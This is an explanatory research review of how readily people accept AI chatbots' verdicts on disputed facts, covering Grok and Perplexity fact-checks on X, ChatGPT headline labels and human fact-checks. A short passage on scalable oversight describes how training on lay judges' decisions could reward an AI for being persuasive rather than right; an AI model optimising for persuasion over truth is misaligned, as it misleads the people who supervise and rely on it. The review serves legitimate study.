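# How readily people accept AI verdicts on disputed facts: the experimental and field evidence

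## What it means to defer to an AI verdict, and how it is measured

People increasingly ask chatbots to settle factual disputes. On the social media platform X, anyone can mention the AI chatbots Grok or Perplexity under a post and get a reply about whether it is true. Meanwhile, human fact-checking has shrunk. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science have begun to study how people respond to the chatbots' answers, particularly whether they believe wrong answers as readily as right ones.

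This report covers contested factual claims, meaning claims that evidence can settle but that sizeable groups of people dispute, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. It excludes questions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory, and facts that nobody disputes, such as the boiling point of water. An AI system gives a verdict when it labels a contested claim true, false or unverifiable, with or without reasons. Researchers check whether the verdict is right by comparing it with a ground truth, usually a ruling by professional fact-checkers or a verified answer from a reference dataset.

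Deference means moving one's belief toward the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. It can be sensible, and usually is when someone takes a pharmacist's word about two drugs. Learning also requires the person to use the evidence or reasoning in the answer to work out what is true, so a bad answer would have moved them less.

Researchers cannot distinguish deference from learning if the AI in their study is always right. Suppose participants get 60% of claims right on their own and 80% after reading the AI's answers. They may have weighed the evidence, or they may have skipped it and copied the AI's verdict in half of the cases where it differed from their own view, which would produce the same improvement. Researchers can separate these explanations only if some verdicts are wrong, because people who weigh the evidence should reject wrong verdicts more often than people who copy.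 The comparison to look for in any experiment is therefore between how often people follow right verdicts and how often they follow wrong ones. A good study also measures what people believed beforehand, because someone who already knows the answer will resist a wrong verdict without having learned anything from the AI.

### Measuring how far a belief moves

In a typical experiment, participants rate a claim, see the AI's answer and rate the claim again. If the rating runs from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), subtracting 50 gives a belief x between -50 and 50. The sign of x shows which side the person is on, and its distance from zero shows how strongly. The AI's stance a is +1 if the AI calls the claim true and -1 if it calls the claim false. Two measures follow, in the form that Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave them in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*:

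- belief shift = a × (x_after − x_before)
- belief switch = 1 if x_before and x_after have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the AI calls a claim true. One person moves from -20 to +10, which is a shift of 30 and a switch. Another moves from -40 to -10, which is also a shift of 30, but this person still thinks the claim is false, so a study that counted only switches would miss the change. A third moves away from the AI's verdict, from +10 to -5. That is also a switch, but the shift is -15, so a switch is a sign of deference only if the person ends up on the AI's side. People who agreed with the AI from the start have less room to move, so someone at +45 can shift by 5 at most. An "unverifiable" verdict does not fit the scheme, because the AI's verdict, a, has to be +1 or -1.

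Neither formula includes whether the claim is true. Replacing a with a number t that is +1 for true claims and -1 for false ones would measure movement toward the truth. When the AI is always right, a and t are equal on every claim, so such studies can't distinguish movement toward the AI's verdict from movement toward the truth.

Researchers interested in accuracy often report discernment, the gap between a person's belief in true claims and in false ones. If someone rates true headlines at 70 out of 100 on average and false ones at 40, discernment is 30. If a chatbot then makes this person more doubtful of every headline, so that the averages fall to 55 and 25, belief in false headlines drops by 15 points but discernment is still 30.

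People can tell true news from false fairly well without AI. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They were also more sceptical of headlines that went against their politics, but they told true from false about equally well whether or not the headlines matched their views. Fact-checkers had already singled out the false stories, which may be easier to spot than the average disputed post. Still, the results suggest that any fact-checker could do as much good by confirming true claims as by refuting false ones.

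### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 100 true-or-false claims, a person judging alone gets 60 right and an AI gets 90 right. If the AI's errors are independent of the person's, the two are both right on 54 claims and both wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 42, of which the AI has 36 right and the person has 6. The person's final score depends on which of those 42 answers they change to match the AI's. The table also shows the results for an AI that gets only 50 claims right, no better than chance.

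| What the person does when the AI disagrees | Claims right, if the AI gets 90 right | Claims right, if the AI gets 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 60 | 60 |
| Follows it in a random half of disagreements | 75 | 55 |
| Follows it in 75% of disagreements where it is right and 50% where it is wrong | 84 | 60 |
| Always follows it | 90 | 50 |
| Follows it only where it is right | 96 | 80 |

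The person in the third row can partly tell good verdicts from bad, and so judges nine more claims correctly than they would by following at random. With the accurate AI, this person still does worse than someone who always follows. With the poor AI they do better, because always following leaves a person with ten fewer correct answers than they started with, while the person in the third row ends with the same number.

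A short formula covers all of these cases. Write p for the person's accuracy and q for the AI's. Among disagreements, let r be the share of right verdicts that the person follows and w the share of wrong ones. The person's accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × q × r − p × (1 − q) × w

The first term counts the mistakes the AI corrects, and the second counts the right answers the person gives up. If a person always follows the AI, r and w are both 1 and the change is q − p. Full deference therefore helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the person on the claims at hand, but users rarely know whether it is. An AI that does well on average may do much worse on some topics, such as breaking news.

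The example also shows why figures for overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, can be hard to compare. With the 90% AI, the person in the third row ends up agreeing with 7 of its 10 wrong verdicts. They were already wrong on 4 of those claims and abandoned a right answer on the other 3. For the same behaviour, one study could report 70% overreliance by counting all 10 wrong verdicts, and another could report 50% by counting only the 6 that the person initially disagreed with.

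An AI's stated confidence helps people choose which verdicts to accept only if it is lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The confidence must also be calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of being right, so about nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because the AI in the example could attach "90% sure" to every one of its 100 verdicts and be perfectly calibrated, and the person still would not know which ten to doubt.

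It is also optimistic to assume that the person and the AI make independent errors. If the same stories mislead both, the person may be wrong about all ten claims that the AI gets wrong. The two would then agree on those claims, so even perfect judgment whenever they disagree could not raise the total above 90.

### What was known from human fact-checks

Before chatbots, the closest things to an AI verdict were professional fact-checks and the warning labels that platforms such as Facebook put on disputed posts. These usually make people's beliefs more accurate. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) describes simultaneous experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the misinformation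 raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points.

Warning labels reduce belief in false headlines even among people who distrust fact-checkers, but by less. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who saw true and false posts either with no labels or with labels on most of the false ones. Labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people most distrustful of fact-checkers. In the United States, Republicans trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do, but Rand, in MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), said that labels also worked on the participants furthest to the right and that there was no sign of a backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) reviewed the wider literature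 in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* and also concluded that people across parties generally update in the correct direction, although some survey experiments found labels from Facebook and Twitter less effective among Republicans.

One exception is *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024), which tested the "disputed" tags that Twitter put on Donald Trump's false allegations of fraud in the 2020 election. It found little to no evidence that the tags made the allegations less believable, and Trump voters with high political knowledge were more likely to judge them true when the tags were present. Many people had already made up their minds on the subject, the tag was weakly worded, and the voters supported the speaker, so it is hard to say which of these weakened the correction. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* notes that existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge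 of the subject all weaken the effect of political fact-checks.

Several studies described by He and colleagues found that mistakenly putting a warning label on accurate news lowers trust in it, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. People were therefore deferring to wrong verdicts well before AI began issuing them.

The other known side effect is that when fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers may take the absence of a label as a sign that a headline has passed a fact-check. This is a reasonable inference. A reader might give a headline a 50% chance of being true and believe that fact-checkers catch half of all false headlines and never mislabel a true one. Out of 100 such headlines, the reader would expect 50 to be true and unlabelled, 25 false and labelled, and 25 false and unlabelled. An unlabelled headline would then have a 50 in 75 chance of being true, or 67%.

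Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, developed and tested a model of this kind. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines, and some of the participants saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false ones. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while the rating of untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, but they were larger in a second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the rest. The model predicted that adding a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines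 would remove the increase for unstamped false headlines, because a missing stamp would then mean that nobody had checked. The increase did disappear, and even reversed slightly, which the model had not predicted. A chatbot that answers "true" as well as "false" resembles this last arrangement, at least for the claims that people ask it about.

### Do people see machines as more objective?

The reputation of machines may set AI verdicts apart. The article *Machine heuristic* defines a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems, rooted in a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than humans. It also develops a questionnaire to measure this shortcut. In fact-checking, people using the shortcut might reason that a computer has no party or career to protect, so its ruling is probably fair. If so, AI verdicts might persuade those who regard human fact-checkers as biased.

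The evidence is mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, warning labels attributed to AI reduced trust more than labels from other sources did among people with little trust in news organisations. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites work by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from human fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more effectively than labels from AI. The Debrief's article *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which 433 participants rated short science posts, some with a notice that AI had generated the text. The notice made accurate posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible, which a general faith in machines cannot explain. However, the notice named AI as the author of the post, and people may react differently to an AI that judges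 what somebody else wrote.

### Why the supervision of AI may depend on lay judges

How well people can judge an AI's answers also matters for AI safety. Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, which works only as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot check unaided. In some of these methods, AI systems argue a case, alone or against each other, before a lay judge, who has no expertise in the question and must decide which answer is right. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer oneself. For this to work, judges have to side with right answers clearly more often than with wrong ones that an AI argues equally well. Otherwise, training on their decisions will reward the AI for being persuasive, whether or not it is right.

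## Asking Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X

Much of what researchers know about how people ask AI for verdicts outside the laboratory comes from X. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering questions under posts in March 2025, usually within minutes. The news site Indicator reported that "is this true?" was the message users sent it most often over the next six months. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot. The exchanges are public, so researchers can see who asked, which post they asked about and what the bot replied.

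Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language fact-checking request that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in the February 2026 version of the paper. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a September revision that added Lin and Pennycook as authors and lowered the count to 1,555,275. In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies about 22 million interactions. Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

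The share of exchanges with Grok that are fact-checks depends on what counts as one. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 exchanges in many languages by the user's purpose, and classed 17.8% of the prompts as attempts to verify something. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) found a share of 21.7% in 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025, but it let one exchange count under several headings, so a question could be both a search for information and a fact-check.

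All of these records show that people ask for verdicts, but not whether they believe them. Someone who asks whether a post is true may accept the answer, ignore it or never read it, and the log is the same in each case. The language model that Wack and Warren used classified 24.4% of verification requests as rhetorical or containing no question, as when a user tags Grok to mock whoever wrote the post.

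### Who asks, and about whose posts

Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats favour Perplexity. In a thread about the paper, Rand put the gaps at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. Users from both parties are more likely to question posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, so Grok's ratings did not favour Republican posts even though Republicans were more likely to use it. Renault and colleagues point out that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers or crowds of ordinary raters found the same pattern. The ratings cover only posts that somebody questioned, so they do not measure how accurate each party's posts are overall.

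About half of the posts that people question may well be true. Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", a total of 47,899. They excluded questioned posts that had been deleted or were themselves replies. Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 of the remaining posts and called 51.4% of them true. The share varied little by topic, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose suspicious claims to check, and only 8% of verdicts in a database of 39 fact-checking organisations were "true".

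With this mix, a bot that answered "false" to everything would be wrong about half the time. People also seem to expect this mix. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true", the median guess fell between 45% and 54%.

### Using Grok in arguments

Many requests come from people who are already arguing. In Mei and colleagues' sample, about half of the exchanges took place deep in a thread, where fact-checking was more common than at the start. The researchers identified ten roles that Grok plays on X and had a language model assign one to each exchange. The most common were "oracle" (34.6%), in which a user simply wants information, "advocate" (19.4%), "adversary" (12.2%) and "truth arbiter" (11.2%).

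Grok acts as a truth arbiter when it answers a question that users dispute, such as whether an image is AI-generated or whether Donald Trump had died in office, as a rumour on X claimed. It acts as an advocate when it supports a view that the user already holds. Users seeking this support tend to open with phrases like "isn't it the case that", and one repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, to use in an argument. Grok becomes an adversary when a user argues against its answer, or when its answer supports the user's opponent.

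Someone who asks an AI to back their side of an argument already agrees with the verdict, so it is their opponent whose belief might change. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) presents evidence for a related motive, which is that users can avoid personal attacks by letting Grok make the correction instead of confronting someone themselves. Here too the verdict is aimed at someone other than the person who requested it, and the request doesn't show whether the target changed their mind.

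Users' replies to Grok are a poor guide to acceptance, because people who accept an answer have less reason to post about it than people who object. Mei and colleagues found criticism of Grok's behaviour in 7.9% of exchanges and praise in 3.9%, but 56.9% of Grok's replies received no reply. Few bystanders see the verdicts. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a similarly small audience in the spring of 2025, with a median of 44 views.

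### Has Grok displaced Community Notes?

Before Grok arrived, X already had Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes correcting posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. If people who used to write or request notes now settle for Grok's answer, that would be indirect evidence that they accept it.

The main evidence that Grok displaces Community Notes is a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator described. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it. In the three months after, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell by statistically significant amounts. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok's introduction and suggested that chatbots may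 substitute for Community Notes, but they said their data did not establish causation.

A projection from three months of data is fragile, because the effects of anything else that changed around March 2025 would be attributed to Grok. The baseline months were also unusual because they included a presidential inauguration and Meta's announcement that it would replace outside fact-checkers with a system of community notes. Both events could have temporarily raised interest in X's version, and a return to normal would then look like a decline.

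Participation had stopped growing before Grok arrived. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the number of people writing notes levelled off at about 40,000 a month in 2024. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes both ratings and active contributors as relatively flat over the two years to November 2025. This is consistent with a modest drop in the spring, but not with a collapse. Volunteers also have reasons to quit that are unrelated to chatbots, since X never publishes about 90% of their notes.

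There is also no sign that Grok displaces Community Notes on individual posts. Bobek and colleagues examined 69,157 posts that someone had asked Grok about, and compared posts with similar topics, engagement and authors. How often users called on Grok under a post was not significantly associated with whether anyone requested a note or whether X displayed one. Grok could still reduce the number of notes overall, because volunteers who start relying on it may stop writing them altogether, including on posts where nobody asks Grok anything.

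Later data are harder to interpret because X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025. Indicator found that their share of displayed notes rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January 2026, so human contributions can fall even when the total is steady. The technology site Mashdigi reported that X has since tested a feature in which Grok drafts a note and people rate and revise it. Grok probably drew some effort away from Community Notes, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the programme had already stalled and might have shrunk anyway.

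The harm from losing notes depends on how useful they were. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok to check. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Volunteers had also written 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules do not allow it to display such notes. However, everyone who sees a post sees the note under it, whereas Grok's answer reaches a few dozen people. A volunteer who asks Grok instead of writing a note may get a faster answer but leave the post uncorrected for everyone else.

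### How accurate the verdicts are

If people do follow the bots, the result depends on how often the bots are right. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. Their ratings differed less sharply on the remaining third. At least one bot must be wrong when one says true and the other says false, so the two bots' average error rate across all the posts both rated is at least 6.8%.

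Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from 2026, and it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones. These rates exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims that Perplexity could not resolve, so they are not directly comparable with the 52.6% figure. If we count only clear agreements and flat contradictions in the 2025 data, the bots agreed at most 79% of the time, which is close to the 2026 result.

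Agreement between the two bots is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may rely on the same misleading reports. Renault and colleagues therefore compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched those of a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time.

That last figure changes how to read the others, because if experts disagree on a third of the posts, even a perfect AI cannot match all of them. A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose every post has one right rating out of three (true, mixed or false), and each fact-checker finds it with probability c. Suppose also that they make errors independently and that their errors fall equally on the two wrong ratings. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

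c² + (1 − c)²/2

For this to equal 0.64, c has to be about 0.79. An AI that is right with probability q would match a fact-checker with probability

q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − c)/2

so a perfect AI, with q = 1, would score only 79%. The table applies this model to the figures from both versions of the study.

| Who is compared with the fact-checkers | Posts | Agreement | Accuracy implied by the model |
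|---|---|---|---|
| Grok bot on X | 100 | 54.5% | 65% |
| Perplexity bot on X | 100 | 57.7% | 69% |
| Grok-4 through the API | 100 | 64% | 79% |
| Other fact-checkers | 100 | 64.0% | 79% |
| Grok-3, September revision | 188 | 57.9% | 73% |
| Other fact-checkers, September revision | 188 | 59.3% | 75% |

The implied accuracies are only illustrations. Fact-checkers and chatbots may well go wrong on the same posts, in which case their agreement overstates the chatbot's accuracy. Some disagreements also don't involve an error. One fact-checker may rate a post true because its statistic is correct, and another may rate it mixed because the post draws a misleading conclusion from that statistic. "Ground truth" in this field is therefore often a professional judgment that other professionals would dispute. Using several fact-checkers per post helps. In the model, at least two out of three would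 choose the right rating on 88% of posts, compared with 79% for one.

Grok did better when the researchers used the API, which lets programmers send questions to a model directly. According to Rand, Grok-4 matched the fact-checkers 64% of the time this way, as often as they matched one another. Several differences could explain the improvement. Grok-4 came out only in July 2025, so an older model wrote many of the replies on X. The bot on X also has to produce a short public answer within minutes, under instructions that xAI writes for that setting. Finally, when a researcher asks about a post months later, the model can use news reports and fact-checks that did not exist when the user asked. If that is the main reason, the better score is weak evidence of how well Grok checks new posts for users.

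Grok's verdicts can also be compared with Community Notes. Wack and Warren's figures for early 2026 imply that Grok had called the post true in about a fifth of the cases where it gave a clear verdict and X displayed a note calling the post misleading. Not all of these verdicts were mistakes, because 37.4% of the notes on posts that Grok had called true dealt with framing, context or details and did not dispute the central claim. Users almost always had Grok's answer before the note appeared.

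### Newer tests of chatbots as fact-checkers

Chatbots have improved since 2025, though not evenly. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks false claims in the news, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. In August 2026, it worked with the American broadcaster NPR to test chatbots with 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did well. The stories were recent, but NewsGuard had already debunked them.

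Models still differ widely in accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested chatbots on questions that American voters might ask before the 2026 midterm elections. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3 and 61% for Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Across all models, 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. These were practical questions with official answers, so the scores do not directly measure how well the models check disputed posts.

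Chatbots still have difficulty checking breaking news and images. The Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), documented inconsistent answers from Grok during the fighting of June 2025. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), during the larger war that began in February 2026 Grok sometimes cited professional fact-checkers and sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

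These corrections fit the research on political claims summarised in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked, and asked them to predict which of its six ratings each claim had received. The models did poorly on their own, and those built to reason at length did little better, but all improved greatly when the researchers supplied relevant evidence they had selected beforehand. A chatbot's accuracy thus depends heavily on whether somebody has already investigated the claim. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the typical request to verify a post on X came about six hours after the post appeared, which is often too early for a fact-check to have been published.

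Users cannot easily make up for this by judging the evidence themselves, because Grok often doesn't identify it. Of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support.

### What the answers do to beliefs

In a preregistered experiment, Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks written by the language models to test whether people believe them and whether it matters if people know which model wrote them. The fact-checks moved participants' beliefs toward the verdict and made them more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they were told it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity.

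The partisan split is better evidence of deference than the average improvement, which does not show how readily people would follow a wrong verdict. Grok's name adds no evidence to an answer, so when the name affects how much people change their beliefs, they are responding partly to the source. This can be reasonable, since someone with good reason to think a source is biased should discount what it says, but party membership is a crude guide to whether a particular verdict is correct.

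Rand also reported that trust in Grok was highly polarised. Republicans used Grok more, so they were probably more receptive when its name appeared, although people can use Grok without believing it. Some of the users Mei and colleagues observed dismissed Grok as a servant of Musk, while others accused it of repeating left-wing ideology and mainstream media views.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT over three rounds. The same chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read that it was biased against their party. This supports the view that people reacted to what they associate with Grok's name. How people respond to chatbots that really do lean left or right is a separate question.

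An AI label without a political reputation may work better. In an experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), participants saw social media posts with randomly varied features, including different kinds of fact-checks. Fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with misinformation, and those attributed to AI reduced it most. However, the outcome was engagement, and people may decline to engage with a post they still believe.

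Users on X choose which bot to ask and have to type its name, so everyone knows the source of the verdict. If Republicans trust Grok more than Democrats do, its verdicts will tend to persuade the people who request them more than they would persuade study participants who had no choice of bot, and they will persuade opponents from the other party less. Rand saw the results as a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". The bots usually don't contradict each other outright, but on 13.6% of the posts that both checked, one answered true and the other false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would have received opposite verdicts.

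## ChatGPT's labels on forty political headlines, and what the human adds

An experiment that predates Renault and colleagues' shows more clearly what happens when an AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI made many mistakes. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT in January 2023 whether each of 40 real headlines about American politics was likely to be true. Half were true and half false, and each half was split evenly between headlines that favoured Democrats and headlines that favoured Republicans.

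Three of the researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into "true", "false" and "unsure". ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

The researchers then showed all 40 headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check written by a human.

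Without any checks, people believed true headlines more often than false ones by about 39 percentage points, a gap called discernment. Showing ChatGPT's answers lowered discernment by 4.5 points, although the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1. When the answers were optional, discernment changed by only 0.3 points. Human-written checks raised it by 18 points. Human checks also raised the gap between sharing true and false headlines by 9 points, while ChatGPT's answers changed it by less than 1 point.

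### Why discernment did not improve

ChatGPT's poor record on true headlines only partly explains why participants did not, on average, gain from its labels, because the labels still contained a lot of information. Someone who rejected every headline labelled "false" and believed all the others would have accepted 16 true headlines and 2 false ones, for a discernment of 70 points. Participants had no way of knowing that this rule would work so well, but they could have gained something from the labels.

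The table breaks down the 4.5-point loss by label. The changes in belief come from DeVerna and colleagues' regression, which compares people who saw ChatGPT's answers with people who saw no checks and adjusts for age and education. Multiplying each change by the share of true or false headlines it applies to gives its effect on discernment. The sign is reversed for false headlines because believing them more means less discernment.

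| Headline and ChatGPT's label | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| All | 40 | | −4.5 |

The four wrong labels did more damage than the labels on the other 16 true headlines did good. The largest loss, though, came from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false. Belief in them should have fallen but rose slightly. The rise was not significant in the researchers' main analysis, so it is safer to conclude only that the correct "false" labels did not help. The human-written checks hardly reduced belief in false headlines either. They helped almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points.

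Attentive readers may already have rejected most of the false headlines, leaving little for a label to correct. The attention check may also have played a part. The researchers told participants to answer "yes" to an invented headline about the sky being yellow, and excluded everyone who didn't, which was more than half of the people in each belief condition. Someone who answered "yes" to everything would have passed this check, and would also have claimed to believe every false headline, whatever its label. If many participants did this, the experiment underestimates how much a correct "false" label helps people who are paying attention.

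### The same headline with and without a wrong label

Among people who saw ChatGPT's answers, belief was about 26 points higher for the true headlines it labeled true than for the true headlines it labeled false. Part of that gap came from the headlines themselves, since people who saw no labels also believed the first set more, by about 9 points. The headlines ChatGPT mislabeled may have sounded less plausible to humans too. The labels account for the remaining gap of about 17 points, with wrong labels lowering belief by 12 and right ones raising it by 5.

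The researchers' main analysis makes the same comparison without adjusting for age and education. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was 12.75 points lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about was 9.1 points higher (1.7 to 16.4).

This design cannot show whether people follow correct verdicts more readily than incorrect ones, because the correct and incorrect verdicts were on different headlines. Testing that would require showing some participants a correct verdict and others an incorrect verdict on the same headline.

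The result for "unsure" is also less secure, since it rests on two headlines. When unsure, ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and readers may have taken this as mild support. They may also have assumed that ChatGPT would have called the headline false if it were, much as people take a missing warning label as a sign that a headline is true. Guessing that the headline was true would usually have been right, because 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true. But neither explanation shows why the same label barely changed belief in those 13. Newer bots that answer "unverifiable" have had less consistent effects.

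### Why the human-written checks did better

The experiment did not test whether the 18-point gain came from people trusting human fact-checkers more than AI. The human-written checks were right about all 40 headlines. Each first stated plainly whether the claim was true or false, then whether the publisher was reliable. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong or vague. Participants who saw them knew that ChatGPT had written them, while those who saw the human-written checks were told only that they would receive fact-checking information.

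The researchers added the human-written checks at the request of the journal's reviewers and collected that data between March and June 2024, a year after the rest. They therefore did not randomly assign participants between the human and AI conditions, and some of the political stories were a year older. The gain still shows that clear and accurate checks could have helped people a great deal with these headlines.

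### People who chose to see the checks

When the checks were optional, people in the belief group opened an average of 21.6 out of 40. Few were selective, since about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a handful.

For false headlines that ChatGPT correctly labeled false, belief was 29 points higher among people who opened the check than among those who didn't. In the sharing group, people who opened a check were 29 to 39 points more willing to share the headline, whatever its label. At first sight, opening the checks seems to have been harmful.

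These gaps almost certainly arose because the people who opened the checks were already more inclined to believe and share headlines. People opened about 54% of the checks, so if each opened check had raised belief in a false headline by 29 points, belief in false headlines would have been about 16 points higher in the group with optional checks than in the control group. It was only half a point higher. The same reasoning applies to sharing, since the group with optional checks was no more willing to share than the control group. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people who opened the checks had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI would get it wrong.

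One result does look like an effect of the labels. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in the headline was 16.6 points lower among people who opened the check than among people who left it closed. People who opened the checks believed every other kind of headline more, so a general inclination to believe cannot explain this result.

People also choose whether to tag Grok on X, so comparing those who do with other users would have the same problem. Even an accurate bot could appear to make people gullible if gullible people were more likely to ask it questions.

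### What depends on ChatGPT's error rate

ChatGPT labelled the forty headlines using a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has long since withdrawn. In two experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1 used a search tool to check recent political headlines. It correctly labelled 85% to 91% of the false headlines and 80% to 91% of the true ones, depending on the experiment and which news sources it could use.

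DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which ran the PolitiFact test mentioned in the previous section and scored each of the 15 models from 0 to 1 for how well it reproduced the site's ratings. Models without search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited anything they had found. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best scores to around 0.9, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the verdict. Telling "mostly true" from "half true" is also harder than telling true from false, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

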